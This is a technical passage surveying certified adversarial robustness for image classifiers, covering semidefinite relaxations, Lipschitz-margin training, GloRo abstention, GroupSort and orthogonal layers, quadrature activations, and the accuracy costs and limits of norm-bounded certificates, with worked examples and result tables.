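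2. The gradient depends on the image only through the slopes of the hidden units, which lie between 0 and 1. The method allows every combination of slopes, including those that no image produces.
3. The ℓ1 norm of a vector is the largest value of its product with a vector t whose entries lie between −1 and 1. The task is now to maximise a sum of products of slopes and entries of t, which resembles a well-known NP-hard problem about dividing a graph into two parts.
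4. The method replaces the individual products with the entries of a matrix P, which must have no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entry above 1. Every real combination of slopes and t gives such a matrix, so the maximum over P cannot be lower than the true maximum. Standard solvers can find it.

Solving this semidefinite program after every update would be too slow, so Raghunathan and colleagues used its dual, a minimisation problem in which every choice of the variables gives a valid upper bound. Training adjusts these variables along with the network's weights, and each step needs only the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. The certificate is then available directly from the training loss. The usual iterative methods approach the largest eigenvalue from below, so the final certificate needs a more careful calculation than the training steps do.

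Minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss is also safer than adversarial training. Adversarial training underestimates that loss where the attack search is weak, which can draw the optimiser towards those regions. The optimiser tends to move away from regions where an upper bound is loose, because the bound overestimates the loss there.

On MNIST, the trained network had a test error of 4.2%, and no ℓ∞ attack of size up to 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. Kolter and Wong's method, from about the same time, certified far more examples at that attack size.

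Later in 2018, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang) extended the approach to ReLU networks of any depth. The new bound gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without it. Zhang (2020) proved in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* that the resulting certificate is exact for networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions, and explained why it is usually too cautious for networks with several.

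### Putting the bound and the margin in one loss

Tsuzuku and colleagues returned to the product bound, which takes far less computation, and trained the network to keep its margin large relative to that bound. In Lipschitz-margin training, the user chooses a target ℓ2 radius c. Each training step then does the following:

1. Run the network on a batch of images to obtain the class scores.
2. Estimate the norm of each layer with one round of power iteration. Combine the norms into a bound L for the whole network, by multiplying them along a chain of layers and adding them where two branches join.
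3. Add √2·c·L to every score except the correct class's.
4. Compute the ordinary loss from these altered scores.
5. Update the weights with the gradient of that loss, including the part that passes through L.

Suppose the margin on an image is 3 and L is 10. With c = 0.1, step 3 adds 1.41 to the rivals' scores, so the correct class still leads by 1.59. With c = 0.3, it adds 4.24, so the correct class trails by 1.24 and the loss is the same as for a misclassified image. Shrinking all the scores no longer helps much, because L shrinks with them and the correct class still trails. The loss on that image stays above ln 2 until the ratio of margin to L increases.

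Unlike Parseval networks and spectral norm regularisation, the method also includes batch normalisation in L. The extra computation is about the same as adding one image to the batch. After training, a longer calculation that starts from 128 random vectors replaces the one-round estimates. It gives an upper bound on a layer's norm, with a less than one in a trillion chance that the bound is wrong.

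On MNIST, the median certified radius was 0.012 for an ordinarily trained network and 1.02 for one trained with Lipschitz-margin training. The attack that Tsuzuku and colleagues used needed a median change of 0.97 to fool the ordinarily trained network. For at least half the test images, the Lipschitz-margin network therefore had a certified radius larger than that median change.

They also trained a 16-layer wide residual network on SVHN and attacked it with an ℓ2 method by Carlini and Wagner. The table gives accuracy in per cent at each perturbation size.

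| Perturbation size (ℓ2) | Lipschitz-margin training | Weight decay | Spectral norm regularisation | Parseval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.38 | 98.31 | 98.27 | 98.30 |
| 0.2 | 86.90 | 72.38 | 73.66 | 71.35 |
| 0.5 | 55.11 | 20.98 | 20.35 | 17.92 |
| 1.0 | 17.69 | 2.02 | 1.39 | 0.94 |

Parseval training and spectral norm regularisation did no better than weight decay overall, while Lipschitz-margin training did much better at every size. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger margins and the treatment of batch normalisation.

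The certificates for this network were much weaker than its results under attack. More than half the test images had a certified radius above 0.029, enough to cover a change of one grey level in about 50 colour values. The attack still failed on 55% of images at 0.5, about 17 times that radius. With a different downsampling method and c = 0.1, the median radius rose above 0.08, but accuracy fell to 86%.

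Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built the margin test into the network's output. Their GloRo networks have an extra output that means "not certified". To compute its score, the network takes the score of each class other than the predicted one and adds ε times a bound on how fast that score can gain on the predicted class's score as the input changes. The largest of these sums is the extra output's score. If the predicted class scores higher than this, the prediction is certified. Otherwise the network abstains.

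With a margin of 3 and a catching-up rate of 14.1, the network answers at ε = 0.1, because the rival class could gain only 1.41. At ε = 0.3 the rival could gain 4.24, which is more than the margin, so the network abstains. If the network classifies an image, no change within ε can make it choose a different class, although it may abstain on the changed image. Training uses an ordinary classification loss and treats the extra output as another wrong class, so abstaining on a training image counts as a mistake.

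The loss can also include the certified radius directly. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, subtract each other class's score from the correct class's score and divide the difference by a bound on its Lipschitz constant. The smallest of these ratios is the certified radius, and the loss rewards making it larger. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the ratios unchanged. The reward applies only to correctly classified images, since the others have no radius to enlarge, and a separate term encourages correct classification.

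Fazlyab and colleagues calculate the constants by splitting each ReLU in the same way as the bound by Combettes and Pesquet. Their version handles deep networks and residual blocks, and they prove it is never worse than the product bound. It is less accurate than LipSDP, but it runs on much larger networks and is fast enough to use during training.

### Orthogonal layers and GroupSort

Training on the bound doesn't remove the limits on what a ReLU network can represent. A network with a product bound of 1 still cannot compute |x|, because a ReLU layer loses part of the gradient whenever some of its units switch off. Anil and colleagues therefore looked for layers that keep the gradient's full length.

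The GroupSort activation function divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the gradient in any norm. The function is still non-linear because the order depends on the input. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and returns the larger and the smaller value of each pair.

MaxMin can compute the absolute value with a product bound of 1:

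1. The first layer turns x into x/√2 and −x/√2. Its spectral norm is 1.
2. MaxMin returns |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2.
3. The second layer multiplies these by 1/√2 and −1/√2 and adds them, which gives |x|. Its spectral norm is also 1.

The weight matrices must preserve the gradient too. Spectral normalisation sets only the largest singular value to 1 and lets the others be much smaller, so the gradient can still shrink in most directions. Anil and colleagues set all the singular values to 1. They proved that any norm-limited network computing a function whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere can use matrices of this kind without changing its output.

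To obtain these matrices, they used a method by Björck and Bowie. Its simplest form repeats the step

A ← 1.5A − 0.5AAᵀA.

Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. The step is the same as the Parseval correction with β = ½, but Parseval networks apply a much smaller correction once after each update. Anil and colleagues apply two or three full steps every time the network runs, and 15 or more at the end of training. In exact arithmetic, stopping early doesn't invalidate the certificate, because one step brings any singular value between 0 and 2 to at most 1. It only makes the network lose some of its gradient.

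Other methods produce an orthogonal matrix without iteration. One is the Cayley transform, described in a survey by Luo and colleagues. It starts from a matrix B with Bᵀ = −B and computes (I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹. The result is orthogonal for every such B, so training can change B freely within that condition. For 2 × 2 matrices, the transform gives every rotation except the one by 180 degrees. In general, it cannot produce an orthogonal matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue.

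Anil and colleagues proved that norm-limited GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a similar result for a family of networks with residual blocks, where a hidden width three more than the number of inputs is enough. Both kinds of network therefore avoid the obstacle that the absolute value posed for ReLU. The theorems do not guarantee that training will find the right weights or that a network of practical size is large enough.

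For certified classification, Anil and colleagues used weights with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 1 and a loss that penalises margins below a chosen threshold. Their printed condition certifies an input against changes of size up to ε if the margin exceeds Kε/2, where K is the network's Lipschitz constant. This condition is too weak. Two scores can each move by Kε in opposite directions, so the margin must exceed 2Kε. For example, the scores x and −x have K = 1 and a margin of 0.08 at x = 0.04. The printed condition would certify this input at ε = 0.1, but a change of 0.04 reduces the margin to zero.

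### Is the product bound good enough?

Many researchers concluded that the product bound had to go. Kuang and colleagues quote seven works that call it loose, conservative or too large. One response was to design layers that satisfy a tighter condition automatically. Sandwich layers, by Wang and Manchester, build their weights so that the whole network meets the LipSDP condition. Convex potential layers, by Meunier and colleagues, compute

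h − (2/‖W‖₂²) · W · ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where h is the layer's input. The semidefinite argument shows that this never increases distances, whereas adding the norms of its two parts would give a bound of 3. With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes −|h|, so it can also represent a function that norm-limited ReLU layers cannot.

Kuang and colleagues argue instead that the product bound becomes tight if training keeps it small. Tsuzuku and colleagues had already found evidence for this with Lipschitz-margin training. The bound was 39.9 times the steepest gradient they could find in an ordinary MNIST network, but only 1.42 times the steepest they could find in one trained with their method. Kuang and colleagues cite a similar side finding by Leino and colleagues.

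But a bound can also become tight because the network has become simpler. The theorem by Huster and colleagues about functions with many bends still applies to ReLU networks, however they are trained. Kuang and colleagues therefore changed the activation as well. Their "quadrature" activation replaces each value x with two values, cos x and sin x. When x changes by a small amount, the point (cos x, sin x) moves the same distance around a circle, so the activation neither stretches nor shrinks small changes.

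The product bound ignores biases, and this activation also removes the need for them in the hidden layers. For example, sin(x) + sin(x + π) is always zero, but two sine units with biases of 0 and π and weights of 1 have a product bound of 2. A quadrature layer represents any shifted sine as a weighted sum of cos x and sin x. Both weights are zero for this sum, so the bound is zero too. A further set of trained scaling factors lets the network rebalance its units without raising the bound.

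Training alternates between two steps:

1. Minimise the classification loss plus μ times the product bound, for some positive number μ.
2. Multiply μ by the current bound divided by the target, L*.

If the target is 10, μ rises by half when the bound is 15 and falls by a fifth when the bound is 8. This method moves the product of the norms towards a chosen value, whereas with a fixed penalty such as Yoshida and Miyato's, the loss determines where the norms settle.

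Kuang and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST at ten targets between 10 and 100. The table shows the training loss at three of those targets. "ReLU, product bound" uses the same training method with ordinary ReLU units.

| Target L* | Sandwich | Convex potential | ReLU, product bound | Quadrature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.40 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.30 × 10⁻³ | 5.48 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 27.8 | 4.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.04 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.70 × 10⁻⁶ |
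| 100 | 2.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.93 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.40 × 10⁻⁹ |

The quadrature network had the lowest loss at the seven largest targets, and convex potential layers had the lowest at the three smallest. With ReLU, the product bound did slightly better than Sandwich layers at the three largest targets, but at a target of 10 its loss was 7.5 times theirs. We would expect this if a tight product bound restricts ReLU networks most.

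These results show that the product bound can compete with semidefinite designs in training, but they provide little evidence about certificates. Kuang and colleagues did not report certified accuracy, and test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target.

A rough conversion suggests that the networks differ less in robustness than their losses imply. If every image had a single rival class and the same lead over it, the losses at L* = 100 would correspond to a lead of 18.6 for the quadrature network and 17.7 for Sandwich, so the quadrature network's certified radius would be only about 5% larger. The same conversion gives the quadrature network a radius of 0.53 at L* = 10 and 0.13 at L* = 100, so the setting with the lowest loss did not give the strongest certificate.

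In a second experiment, Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders with a Lipschitz limit of 1, measured in a norm that each network learned. The quadrature network's reconstruction error was 12–24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. The other designs, including MaxMin, did no better than principal component analysis or only slightly better. This is better evidence that the new activation helps under a tight limit, but the task involved no class labels or attacks.

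### The cost in accuracy

Certified training usually lowers accuracy on unchanged images. On SVHN, Lipschitz-margin training lowered it by about two percentage points, and the version with the larger certified radius lowered it by about twelve. If the radius that training aims to certify is very large, the best network gives the same answer for every image.

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz limit need not reduce accuracy, since every unconstrained network has a 1-Lipschitz counterpart with the same accuracy. They argue that the loss function determines how training balances accuracy against robustness.

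In a small example, three training images lie on a line at 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The outer two are positive and the middle one is negative. The classifier outputs one score, whose sign gives the class and whose slope may not exceed 1. The loss on each image is ln(1 + e^−τm), where m is the score (with its sign reversed for the negative image) and τ is a number the user chooses before training.

| τ | Best scores at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 | Correct | Certified radius of correct images |
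|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73, 0.63, 0.73 | 2 of 3 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.053, −0.047, 0.053 | 3 of 3 | about 0.05 |

With τ = 1, the loss keeps falling noticeably as margins grow, so the classifier with the lowest loss misclassifies the middle image to increase the margins on the other two. With τ = 100, a margin of 0.05 already makes the loss small, and a mistake makes it very large, so the best classifier gets all three images right. The switch between the two classifiers happens at τ ≈ 11. Both obey the same Lipschitz limit, so the choice between accuracy and a large radius depends only on the loss.

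The argument covers all 1-Lipschitz functions, but in practice a particular architecture with a small product bound may represent only some of them. Also, no loss can certify every image at a radius larger than the data allow. In the example, the images are 0.1 apart, so no classifier can get all three right and be robust at each beyond a distance of 0.05.

Certified and adversarially trained networks should be compared with care because their accuracies are measured under different attack budgets. The best adversarially trained networks in Liang and Huang's 2021 comparison kept about 59.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. Such attacks can change an image by an ℓ2 distance more than 12 times the standard budget of 0.141 for certified networks on this dataset.

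### What the certificates leave out

A certificate covers one norm and one radius. On a 32 × 32 colour image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.141 covers a change of 36 grey levels in a single colour value, but not a change of one grey level in every value, which has an ℓ2 length of 0.22. Raghunathan and colleagues' ℓ∞ certificates, with a radius of 0.1, cover changes of up to 0.1 in all the pixels at once, but not a larger change to one pixel.

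Many harmless changes are also far outside these budgets. Brightening every colour value in such an image by 0.1 moves it by 5.5 in ℓ2, about 39 times the standard budget. Shifting or rotating it slightly can also move it far, because most of the pixel values along the edges of objects change. The network may still classify these images correctly, but a certificate at 0.141 does not guarantee this.

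The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, although Murray's experiments suggest that rounding matters mainly when an attacker supplies the weights.
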